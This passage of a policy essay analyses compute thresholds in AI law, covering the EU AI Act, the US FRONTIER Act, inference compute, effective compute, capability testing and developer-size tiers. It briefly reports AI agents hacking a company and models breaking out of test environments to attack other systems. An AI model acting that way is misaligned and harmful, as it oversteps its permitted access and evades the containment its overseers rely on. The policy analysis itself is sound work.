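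The criterion can also leave a model above the threshold without a responsible provider. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, and another adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the addition is 22% of the original, so on a literal reading the second company is not a provider and doesn't have to notify the Commission. If the first company had done the extra training, it would have had to notify the Commission. The Commission could still intervene, since the criterion is only indicative and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

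The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, which is plausible, but smaller modifications can do so too. If another company had turned V3 into R1, the first round of reinforcement learning would have used about a fifth of V3's compute by Epoch AI's estimate, though all the additional training would have used about 5% by DeepSeek's record of hours. Cursor's work on Composer 2 took about three times as much compute as the base model, or nine times the criterion. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications met the criterion and that it was mainly meant for the future.

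### Ord's argument about computation in use

None of these counting rules covers what happens after release. Ord argues that this could undermine thresholds altogether. Citing earlier studies, he suggests that a tenfold increase in inference compute often improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute. His rule of thumb treats each tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to about a fivefold increase (10^0.7) in pre-training compute. Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations. The range in the studies puts the equivalent between about 10^26 and 10^28.

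Such an increase is practical for a single important task. A model with 37 billion active parameters that normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer would need about 7.4 × 10^17 operations to write 10 million tokens, say in 10,000 separate attempts. A single A100 processor could perform these operations in 40 minutes at full rated speed. Ord expects the largest gains where someone can check the solution objectively, as in mathematics and programming. Breaking into a computer system is arguably such a task, because an attacker can see whether an attempt has worked.

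Ord sees no easy way to add inference to the threshold. The existing rules single out dangerous models, but a total that included inference would depend on how each customer uses a model. A possible fix is a second, lower threshold, for example 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. He thinks this would complicate the rules and make the boundaries less clear.

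Ord treats inference during training separately, because a developer can use a reasoning model to write better training data and then repeat the process with the improved model. The EU total would include much of this computation, but Ord worried that oversight would begin only at deployment, so a company could keep improving a model that outsiders knew nothing about. The Commission's later guidelines partly address this. Under them, companies should give notice before a large run starts, and a model counts as being on the market if a company uses it internally in a process essential to a product.

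The main limitation of inference at deployment, according to Ord, is that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more computation doesn't help. A model like GPT-4 might have made little use of 100,000 times the normal amount. He adds that developers were quickly raising that plateau, and that OpenAI had demonstrated o3 with 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model. Also, if every answer takes 100 times the computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so this route is better suited to a few hard problems than to mass use.

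Erben and colleagues reply that inference techniques are for downstream users to adopt and therefore fall outside a threshold aimed at developers. This division of responsibility is defensible, but it doesn't make the training total a better measure of what a model can do. A stronger reply is that inference cannot replace training on every task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a response to a later analysis by Ord, accepts that extra inference is often more efficient than extra reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve. But reinforcement learning also lets a model do things that no amount of inference had achieved. The article adds that the price of reaching a given ability falls rapidly, which helps ordinary users but also makes Ord's scenario cheaper.

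There is also good evidence that reasoning depends on strong pre-training. DeepSeek's method learns only from differences between answers to the same question. With 64 answers per question, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts gets at least one right on about 6% of questions and has no success to learn from on the rest. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts gets at least one right on about 96%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that, for a given amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pre-training loss consistently perform better afterwards. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor found the same with that model.

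Pre-training compute therefore remains relevant as a sign of what later training could achieve. But this doesn't justify a threshold of 10^25, because V3 was a strong enough base for R1 with a third of that compute.

### A sum without a scaling law

The legal totals weight every included operation equally, whatever its stage. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Suppose two developers have each used 5 × 10^24 operations for pre-training a model and 5 × 10^22 for post-training it. If one triples pre-training, its total rises to about 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, while if the other triples post-training, its total rises to about 5.2 × 10^24, well below the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimate, the second model improves at least as much as the first, with a hundredth of the additional operations.

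Giving post-training a weight of 100 would not fix this for long. Once a developer uses as much computation for post-training as for pre-training, tripling either one takes the same additional amount, and the appropriate weight is closer to one. The weights can't be derived from the 2020 or 2022 scaling law, because both groups fitted their formulas to pre-training alone. A total that combines the stages still indicates how much computation the developer used, but no published curve relates it to loss or ability.

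Researchers have begun to fit curves to the later stages. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that performance in reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, instead of a power law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the expected reward, such as the share of problems solved, R₀ is its starting value, and A is its ceiling. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 10^22, a model solves 40% of problems after 10^22 operations, 56% after 10^23 and 59.6% after 10^24, so the last tenfold increase adds little.

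Curves fitted to the early part of a run closely predicted its later results, so a developer can use them to plan. A regulator would find them harder to use, because the ceiling differs between training methods, and a method that does better with little compute can do worse with more. Studies also differ in what they measure. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts operations, but notes that earlier work often used running time or training steps, which don't convert directly into the total that a legal threshold counts.

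*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning. Larger models generally learned more from the same compute, but the advantage levelled off, and the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds power laws for the best model size and training settings in reinforcement learning outside language modelling, and notes that few such studies exist.

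The evidence on inference is even thinner. One of the two studies behind Ord's rule of thumb used board games, and he warns that the benefit varies greatly between tasks. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* comes closest to connecting two stages, relating results after reinforcement learning to both pre-training loss and the compute used afterwards. To use such a relation, a regulator would need to know the training method and the separate amounts for the two stages, and a single cumulative total shows neither.

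## Whether a threshold needs a scaling law at all

No published curve relates the compute totals used in law to a model's abilities, and the argument from compute to danger is weak at several steps. How much this matters depends on what officials conclude when a model crosses a threshold. They may conclude that the model has a certain ability or poses a certain danger, which is the predictive reading. On the sorting reading, they conclude only that the model is among the largest of its day and deserves a closer look. Sorting needs a much weaker link between compute and danger, just as a doctor needs a much weaker link between age and illness to invite everyone over 65 for a check-up than to prescribe them all heart medicine.

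Supporters of thresholds often mix the two readings. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, uses the sorting reading when it calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". But it also suggests that courts could use training compute as a sign that a developer should have foreseen some harm, which works only if compute predicts danger.

### Compute as a first filter

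Heim and Koessler make the best case for sorting. They argue that the cruder a measure is, the less should depend on it. Compute is a crude proxy for risk, so crossing a threshold should mainly lead to duties such as notifying the authorities and testing the model. The test results are better evidence of risk, so the choice of safeguards should be based on them. Other laws use simple numbers in this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create, and that rule can work without a curve relating users to harm.

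Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before training and cloud providers can check it by how long the chips ran. Heim and Koessler also consider it hard to game. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less useful, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

The last argument is less convincing close to a threshold. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, warns that developers might stop training just short of it to avoid regulation. By the published Chinchilla constants, cutting a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 operations raises the predicted loss by only about 0.1%. Developers at the frontier, who use many times the threshold amount, would have to make much larger cuts to stay below it.

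Sorting models by compute also spares small developers. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether regulation should depend on compute or on a model's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that somebody still has to decide which models to test for those risks. Testing every new model would be a heavy burden on start-ups, and most of the tests would find nothing. A higher compute threshold leaves far fewer models to test. In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations, about ten times as many as it found above 10^25.

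This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $10 million and one of 10^26 about $104 million, including an allowance for failed attempts. Heim and Koessler cite a study that found the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $10 million run would cost less than $3 million in 2028, and many more companies could afford it.

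A filter can be useful even if the link between compute and danger is weak. Suppose there are 1,000 models, and compute and danger correlate at 0.5, about what a chain of three links would give if each had a correlation of 0.8. If both follow a bell curve, the 20 models with the most compute would include about three of the 20 most dangerous, while 20 models chosen at random would include fewer than one on average. The 100 models with the most compute would include about nine of the 20 most dangerous. The filter is far better than chance at choosing models to test, but it is no evidence that the remaining models are safe.

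### What is left of the six premises

The sorting reading still needs all six premises, but in weaker forms.

1. **More compute gives lower loss.** Sorting needs only a tendency for the largest runs of the day to produce the best models. The exponent and the floor of the scaling law don't matter.
2. **This holds at 10^25 and 10^26 operations.** Once models of that size exist, evaluators can test them, and nobody has to extrapolate. For the next, larger model, it is enough that it *might* have abilities that no tested model has.
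3. **Lower loss means more capability.** Sorting can leave out the loss and relate compute directly to general ability. It doesn't require compute to predict any single skill, which is where Owen's forecasts had their largest errors.
4. **More capability means more danger.** New dangerous abilities need only be more likely to appear first in the most capable general models. Specialised programs such as MegaSyn are an exception, and Heim and Koessler leave them to other rules.
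5. **A FLOP buys the same for everyone.** This has to hold only roughly, and only among models of the same period. If every developer becomes twice as efficient, the ranking by compute stays the same. If one developer is far ahead in efficiency, the ranking goes wrong.
6. **Training compute is the compute that matters.** Post-training and long reasoning can improve every model, as long as they don't change the order much. Heim and Koessler expected in 2024 that such improvements would rarely let a model catch up with one that had used orders of magnitude more compute. Smaller gaps have closed, since o3 scored well above GPT-4.5 although OpenAI built it on the older GPT-4o.

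Heim and Koessler write that compute as a proxy for risk "hinges on the validity of scaling laws". That is true if a threshold is meant to predict what a model can do. A threshold meant only to identify the most advanced models could still work if scaling laws failed, because larger models might still be the best ones even if each tenfold increase in compute added less than expected. This kind of threshold depends more on developers using similar methods. Erben and colleagues found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened as developers turned to other ways of improving models. They still recommend thresholds for identifying the most advanced models, but not for tracking a fixed level of ability.

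### Whether the laws sort or predict

The AI Act contains elements of both readings. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary by its research service, states that the law regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". Recital 111 says thresholds should be "strong predictors", and Article 51 presumes high-impact capabilities on the basis of compute. This sounds predictive, but the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the presumption is about a model's rank. The Commission's explanation, reported by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, also fits sorting. It said that the capabilities of models above the threshold are "not yet well enough understood", which is a good reason to examine those models.

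A fixed threshold is harder to reconcile with sorting models. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds above the frontier, which catch only models larger than any that exist, from thresholds at the frontier and below it. A threshold below the frontier gives a wide safety margin but is the most likely to burden harmless models. In 2024, they placed the EU threshold at the frontier and the US threshold above it.

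Both thresholds have fallen about tenfold relative to the largest known training run since 2023, although no legislature changed either number. The largest run of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, with about 5 × 10^25 operations, or five times the EU threshold. By September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. That is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American threshold of 10^26, so the American threshold is now as far below the largest run as the EU threshold was in 2023. Heim and Koessler argue that the Act must refer to a group of models that changes over time, because otherwise it would have named a date for the comparison. On that interpretation, the EU threshold has to change too.

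The duties are also heavier than a pure sorting rule would justify. Notification, evaluation and risk assessment help officials and companies find out what a model can do, but the duties to reduce risks and secure the model go further. Heim and Koessler accept such precautions if providers can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary, and they hoped that codes of practice would match the safeguards to the test results. The Act doesn't make it easy to leave the class altogether, since it treats a successful rebuttal as an exception. The consequences can be serious, because the Commission gained the power on 2 August to restrict a model's access to the market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

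Heim and Koessler also propose that, other things being equal, stricter duties should have higher thresholds. The EU and the Biden administration did the reverse, since the EU has both the lower threshold and the heavier duties. Biden's order mostly required reports, so it was much closer to a sorting rule.

A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology goes furthest in using training compute to predict a system's abilities. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the rule has prohibited certain transactions since January 2025 if they involve AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Other transactions require notification above 10^23 operations. The notification requirement can work as a filter, but the prohibition is predictive because it depends on the size of the training run, without any test of what the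 system can do.

### How many models the thresholds catch

Epoch AI's newest published count dates from June 2025 and was still on its website in November 2026. It lists 33 models with an estimated 10^25 operations or more. Only two, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below 10^25 but could not rule out that they had reached it.

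Epoch AI had precise information for only 9 of the 33 models. For many of the others, it estimated compute from test scores, using models of known size for comparison. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Five of those models had used less than 10^25 operations, but the method placed two of the five above that level. Because the method assumes that compute sorts models by ability, its estimates can't be used to test whether it does. The errors also show that outsiders need training details or records of chip use to check a threshold reliably.

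Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of frontier AI models up to the end of 2028. They project the total computation used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case, and assign 30% to 40% of it to training models that companies release. They then divide that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

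In those years, each tenfold range of model size received about ten times as much total compute as the range below it, which implies that each range contained roughly the same number of models. As the largest runs grow, more of these ranges lie above a fixed threshold, so more new models exceed it each year than the year before. By contrast, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at about 14 to 16 a year in the median forecast.

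Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes similar projections for 10^26. Its figures match those Crowell & Moring attributed to unnamed analysts.

| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's count, June 2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Epoch AI's projection for the start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 (90% interval: 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval: 45 to 148) |
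| Epoch AI's projection for 2030 | Not given | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |

The forecasts for 10^26 now look rather high. Epoch AI's median case assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10^27 operations by September 2026, ten times the largest one Epoch AI knew of. Companies may have kept larger runs secret, but Crowell & Moring also put only a handful of models above 10^26 in mid-2026. The forecast for 10^25 depends less on the largest runs.

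None of these figures is a count of the models that a law covers. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's rules don't apply to models available only elsewhere, such as in China, which would make the number of covered models smaller. Companies that substantially modify someone else's model could make that number larger.

The number of models the filter catches matters because officials have to examine them. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If all of Epoch AI's 33 models were on the EU market, there would be about one model per staff member. With 165 models, there would be between four and five per staff member.

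### Models on the wrong side

A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced general models can fail by including other models or by missing some of the most advanced. Epoch AI's list contains several models whose inclusion is doubtful. Aramco's Metabrain and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, for example, each used about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, a fortieth of Grok-3's total. They might be good models, but by mid-2025 they were not among the largest.

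Inflection-2's developer reported using 1.0 × 10^25 operations. The EU presumption applies only above that number, so whether it covers the model depends on how the figure was rounded. The developer said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI nevertheless listed Inflection-2.5 at 10^25, because it performed better than Inflection-2 and had presumably used at least as much compute.

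The video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 were probably also trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning were unsure whether such models would count as general-purpose, but the Commission's guidelines later included models that turn text into video. These models could cause harm, for instance by producing fake footage. But their training compute is no reason to expect them to match the most advanced language models at programming or biology, so the presumption fits them badly.

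DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest example of a capable model that falls below the threshold. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI believes took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but an efficient architecture and a small amount of reinforcement learning kept its training compute below half the threshold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably below the threshold too. Their training compute as counted under the law could be higher than Epoch AI's estimates if OpenAI used larger models to write private training text for them.

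An error in ranking two models does no harm if both are on the same side of the threshold. Transformer quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI's rough estimates are 6.4 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4.5 and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic updated to make 3.6. The EU threshold covers both models, but a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have covered GPT-4.5 and probably missed Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the better coder by You's account.

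### Two failures with opposite corrections

Critics often say that a fixed threshold goes out of date, which can mean two things. As companies spend more on training and chips get cheaper, ordinary models cross the threshold, and it has to be raised to avoid covering too many of them. Meanwhile, better data and methods let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations, so capable models stay below the threshold unless it is lowered.

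Both failures can happen at once, and correcting one makes the other worse. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would exempt Metabrain and Pangu Ultra, but it would also exempt GPT-4.5 and leave R1 even further below the threshold. Lowering it to 3 × 10^24 would cover R1 and DeepSeek-V3, but also Qwen-2.5 72B (7.9 × 10^24), a mid-sized Llama 3 model (6.3 × 10^24) and many others like them.

The largest known training run has grown tenfold since December 2023, so a threshold kept at a fixed ratio to it would now be 10^26. A threshold that tracked a constant level of ability would be about 4.4 × 10^23 by the middle estimate of efficiency gains, more than 200 times lower. The existing threshold of 10^25 lies between the two and tracks neither the largest runs nor a constant level of ability well.

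The right way to adjust a threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to sort developers, it should rise with the largest training runs, and efficiency gains that all developers share are not a problem because they don't change the developers' order. If it is meant to predict danger, it should fall as methods improve, and a rise in the number of models above it may simply mean that more models are dangerous. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving thresholds in both directions. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* mentions the dilemma in a closing note but doesn't resolve it.

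That article does state one condition for raising the threshold, which is that tests find nothing dangerous in the current largest models. Once a dangerous ability has appeared, regulators also have to find the smaller models that acquire it later, and a threshold that rises with the largest models will miss those. The ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks may already have appeared, since Stan reports that an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face shortly before the EU's enforcement powers began.

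## What could replace or repair a fixed number

Proposals for repairing the thresholds range from changing the number to dropping compute as the measure. Most would restore one of the conditions that the laws left out. Compute was attractive because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it, and restoring a condition usually means losing one of those advantages.

### A higher number

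For the EU, the simplest repair is to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. In their JRC study, Erben and colleagues recommend that the threshold identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which is a natural test for any new number. They also propose regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They acknowledge that such advice can quickly become outdated, and write that a year earlier they would probably have recommended something else.

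A higher number could restore the link to the Act's own definition, which refers to the most advanced models. But it restores none of the conditions in the scaling papers, and it moves the threshold ten times further from the runs the researchers measured.

Public counts suggest that a threshold of 10^26 would also have missed the target of 10 to 20 models. Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 in June 2025 and two above 10^26. About 30 are projected to be above 10^26 at the start of 2027, so a fixed threshold might meet the target only briefly, between covering too few models and covering too many.

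A higher threshold would exempt some of the best models from the presumption. According to Sam McCandlish, these include most of the Claude models that Anthropic trained in 2026. The Commission could still designate such models individually, but it would have to build a case for each one, which the presumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

The Commission has been slow to use its power under Article 51(3) to change the threshold. It had not committed to a change by April 2026, when Bertuzzi called the question an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while staying predictable for companies. In late August, after enforcement had begun, Michelle Lopes Maldonado still gave the threshold as 10^25 in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

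### A number that moves with the largest runs

A legislature could avoid repeated amendments by writing a formula into the law instead of a number. For example, the threshold could be a fixed fraction of the largest known training run. In December 2023, the EU threshold was one fifth of the largest run, and keeping that ratio would have given these values:

| Date | Largest known run | Threshold at one fifth |
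|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 (Gemini Ultra) | 10^25 |
| February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| September 2026 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 10^26 |

The rule compares each model only with others of its time, which restores part of the condition that training methods stay comparable. It doesn't correct for differences between developers in the same year, so it would have missed DeepSeek-V3 and R1, as the fixed threshold did. It also stops covering models once they are no longer among the largest, even though they are as dangerous as before.

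Such a formula makes one company's legal position depend on another's training run. xAI's Grok-3 would have raised the threshold above the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI could not have known this when it planned the run. The largest run may also be secret, or outsiders may have to estimate its compute from test scores. When Epoch AI checked that method, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. An error of up to that size in the latest figure would put the threshold anywhere between 4.5 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^26.

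Tying the threshold to the fifteenth-largest model instead would make it less sensitive to a single training run and more directly fit the aim of covering 10 to 20 models. But officials would need reliable figures for at least fifteen models, and Epoch AI had precise information for only 9 of the 33 on its list. A moving threshold therefore needs mandatory reporting from companies with models below it as well as above it.

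How often officials review the number also matters, because the largest runs have grown in jumps. In the table, nearly all the growth came in the first 14 months. A regulator who applied the one-fifth rule every six months from December 2023 would have caught up with that growth by June 2025, while one who applied it every two years would have kept 10^25 until December 2025, ten months after Grok-3.

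The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, provides for a review at least every two years. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July with Lori Trahan and four other members. It would define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise that number by regulation but not lower it. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

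The bill's criteria conflict with that restriction. The Under Secretary must set the threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If methods improve at the middle estimate of 2.83 times a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. Meeting the criteria would then require a threshold about eight times lower, which the Under Secretary would have no power to set. The one-way rule makes sense if the only worry is that the threshold will come to cover ordinary models, but it can't deal with dangerous abilities that come to need less compute than the threshold.

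### Compute adjusted for efficiency

Effective compute is the number of operations that a fixed reference method would have needed to reach the same performance as a given model. If a new method needs 10^25 operations to match what the reference method achieves with 4 × 10^25, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 and the efficiency multiplier is 4. A threshold set in effective compute would restore the condition that training methods stay comparable, and could also correct for differences in data and architecture.

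To find the multiplier, a regulator first needs a curve for the reference method, and the published Chinchilla formula could serve as one. It predicts a loss of 1.845 for the best model at 10^25 operations and 1.799 at 10^26, so a model that reached 1.799 with only 10^25 operations would have an effective compute of 10^26. The regulator would then test each new model on the same text and look up its loss on the curve.

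The result is very sensitive to small errors in the measured loss. By the same formula, lowering the loss from 1.845 to 1.835 raises effective compute by about half. A slightly different sample of text could change the loss by that much. The curve is also an extrapolation at 10^25. Confirming it would mean training a deliberately outdated model at that scale, which would cost about $10 million at the 2023 white paper's prices.

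Measuring performance with benchmarks creates a different problem, because the multiplier varies from test to test. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 on competition mathematics and lower on reading comprehension. With Llama's training method as the reference, V3's effective compute is therefore above Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 operations on the mathematics test and below it on the reading test. A single figure for V3 would require choosing one test or an average of several.

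Post-training also makes it harder to choose a measure. GPT-4o and o3 had the same pre-training loss, so a multiplier based on loss would give them the same effective compute, although o3 is far more capable. A multiplier based on benchmarks would give o3 a higher figure. But a regulator who uses benchmark scores to calculate effective compute has already tested the model's ability, and gains little by converting the scores into a number of operations.

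A simpler version applies one average rate of progress to everyone. Anderljung and colleagues suggested something similar in 2023, a threshold that falls according to a formula. But nobody knows the rate. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 2.6 × 10^25 under the lowest estimate of yearly efficiency gains, 4.4 × 10^24 under the middle one and 10^23 under Epoch AI's best guess. This 260-fold spread is larger than the error the adjustment is meant to correct in most individual models.

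Developers are better placed to measure their own multipliers, because they can train small models with old and new methods and compare them. But those figures would show competitors which methods work, and a company near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the comparison that gives the lowest multiplier. If gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the change to transformers, small runs would also understate the multiplier for the final model. Effective compute seems more useful as a reason to lower a threshold occasionally than as a quantity to write into law.

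### Tests of what a model can do

The scaling papers measured loss, but the laws use compute as a sign of ability and danger. Testing a model for dangerous abilities removes the need to infer them from compute. It also makes most of the other conditions unnecessary, since a test result does not depend on how the developer divided its compute budget or on which operations the law counts.

US federal policy took this approach in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order calls for classified benchmarks of cyber abilities to determine whether a system is a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define that term, but gave the National Security Agency and other bodies until 1 August to develop the definition and the benchmarks. Developers can volunteer a covered model for government review of up to 30 days before they release it to other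 trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The approach covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. Because the benchmarks are classified, a developer may not know what the threshold is, and outsiders can't judge whether it is set correctly. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers might decline to take part, that officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

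Using tests to decide which models are covered is also circular. Officials can buy access to a released model, but they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one. Under a voluntary framework, coverage can therefore depend on a test that the developer has to agree to first. A compute threshold avoids this problem because the developer has to report before anyone knows what the model can do.

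Review soon stopped being purely voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model that showed advanced cyber abilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the administration's approach was in effect approval before release, and that it had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

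The main objection in principle is that tests come after training, or at least after part of it. A finished model can cause harm inside the company before its release. In her office's press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A test scheduled for the release date would come too late to prevent that. Developers can test intermediate versions during training, but somebody still has to decide in advance which training runs need such tests.

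Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. If a model breaks into a certain kind of system once in 200 independent attempts on average, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 1,000 has a 99% chance of getting in at least once. Passing the test shows only that success is rare, which may not stop an attacker with enough computation to keep trying.

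Later training can make a correct test result obsolete. Officials would have learned little about R1 from a test of DeepSeek-V3. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by requiring a new report when a developer deploys a substantially modified model. Its examples of a substantial modification include releasing the weights and letting users fine-tune the model, which can make a model more dangerous without adding any training compute, so on this point the bill is better than any count of operations. But the bill defines a modification as substantial if it makes a new risk assessment necessary, which is nearly circular, and leaves the Under Secretary to write usable criteria within 180 days.

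Maldonado wants Congress to go further and replace the compute definition with one based on relevant abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would develop it with companies and update it regularly. This would solve the problem she sees in existing laws, which can treat equally capable models differently. But a start-up might then have to run expensive evaluations just to learn that it was exempt, unless some simpler measure excused it first. Training compute is an obvious candidate for that measure, so her proposal may still need a compute threshold to decide who must run the evaluations.

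### The developer's size and spending

A law can also base coverage on how much a company invests in AI. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter of the FRONTIER Act, argues that linking coverage to large investments would let "smaller innovators" build new technology without needless federal paperwork. Officials can audit investment more easily than the details of a training run, and investment changes more slowly than a model does.

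According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the bill has three tiers, and each includes the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months and include those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
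| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly independent audit; register |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Retain a licensed outside organisation for continuing assessment |

Measuring spending captures work that compute totals leave out. The bill counts money for development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. That should include failed experiments and auxiliary models, which take up much of a frontier company's computation but don't appear in any one model's total. A company that used the lessons of ten failed runs to make an eleventh efficient would have high total spending even though its released model had a low compute total.

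However, the spending test matters only once a developer has crossed 10^26 operations. A company that spent $15 billion on research and trained an excellent model with 9 × 10^25 operations would not be a frontier developer. Even for a company in the top tier, the safety framework has to cover only its "frontier models". If McCandlish's figures count operations as the bill does, the framework would not have to cover most of the Claude models from 2026.

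The revenue test can also miss laboratories that have money but no revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, welcomes the bill's new tiers because an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have let a rich laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any duties. (The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also notes the revenue threshold in that draft's definition of a frontier developer.) The new tiers only partly fix this. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue would have the basic duties but would not count as large, because a large developer must meet both the revenue and the spending tests.

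A possible drafting slip widens the gap. The bill defines affiliates only as companies linked "through an intermediary". On a literal reading, a directly owned subsidiary isn't an affiliate, so a big technology company could move its model development into such a subsidiary with little revenue and stay out of the higher tiers. Courts might well reject that reading, but the wording would be easy to fix.

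The deeper objection is that size measures how much a company can afford, which is only loosely related to danger. A small company can fine-tune a powerful open model for very little money, and generating nerve agent designs with MegaSyn did not take a frontier budget. Size is a reasonable basis for deciding who must pay for an outside auditor, but a poor one for deciding that a model needs no attention. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the top tier would contain roughly five companies, which makes supervision manageable and leaves everyone else under lighter rules.

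### The dispute over 10^25

The choice of number became a political issue in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. This threshold was the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

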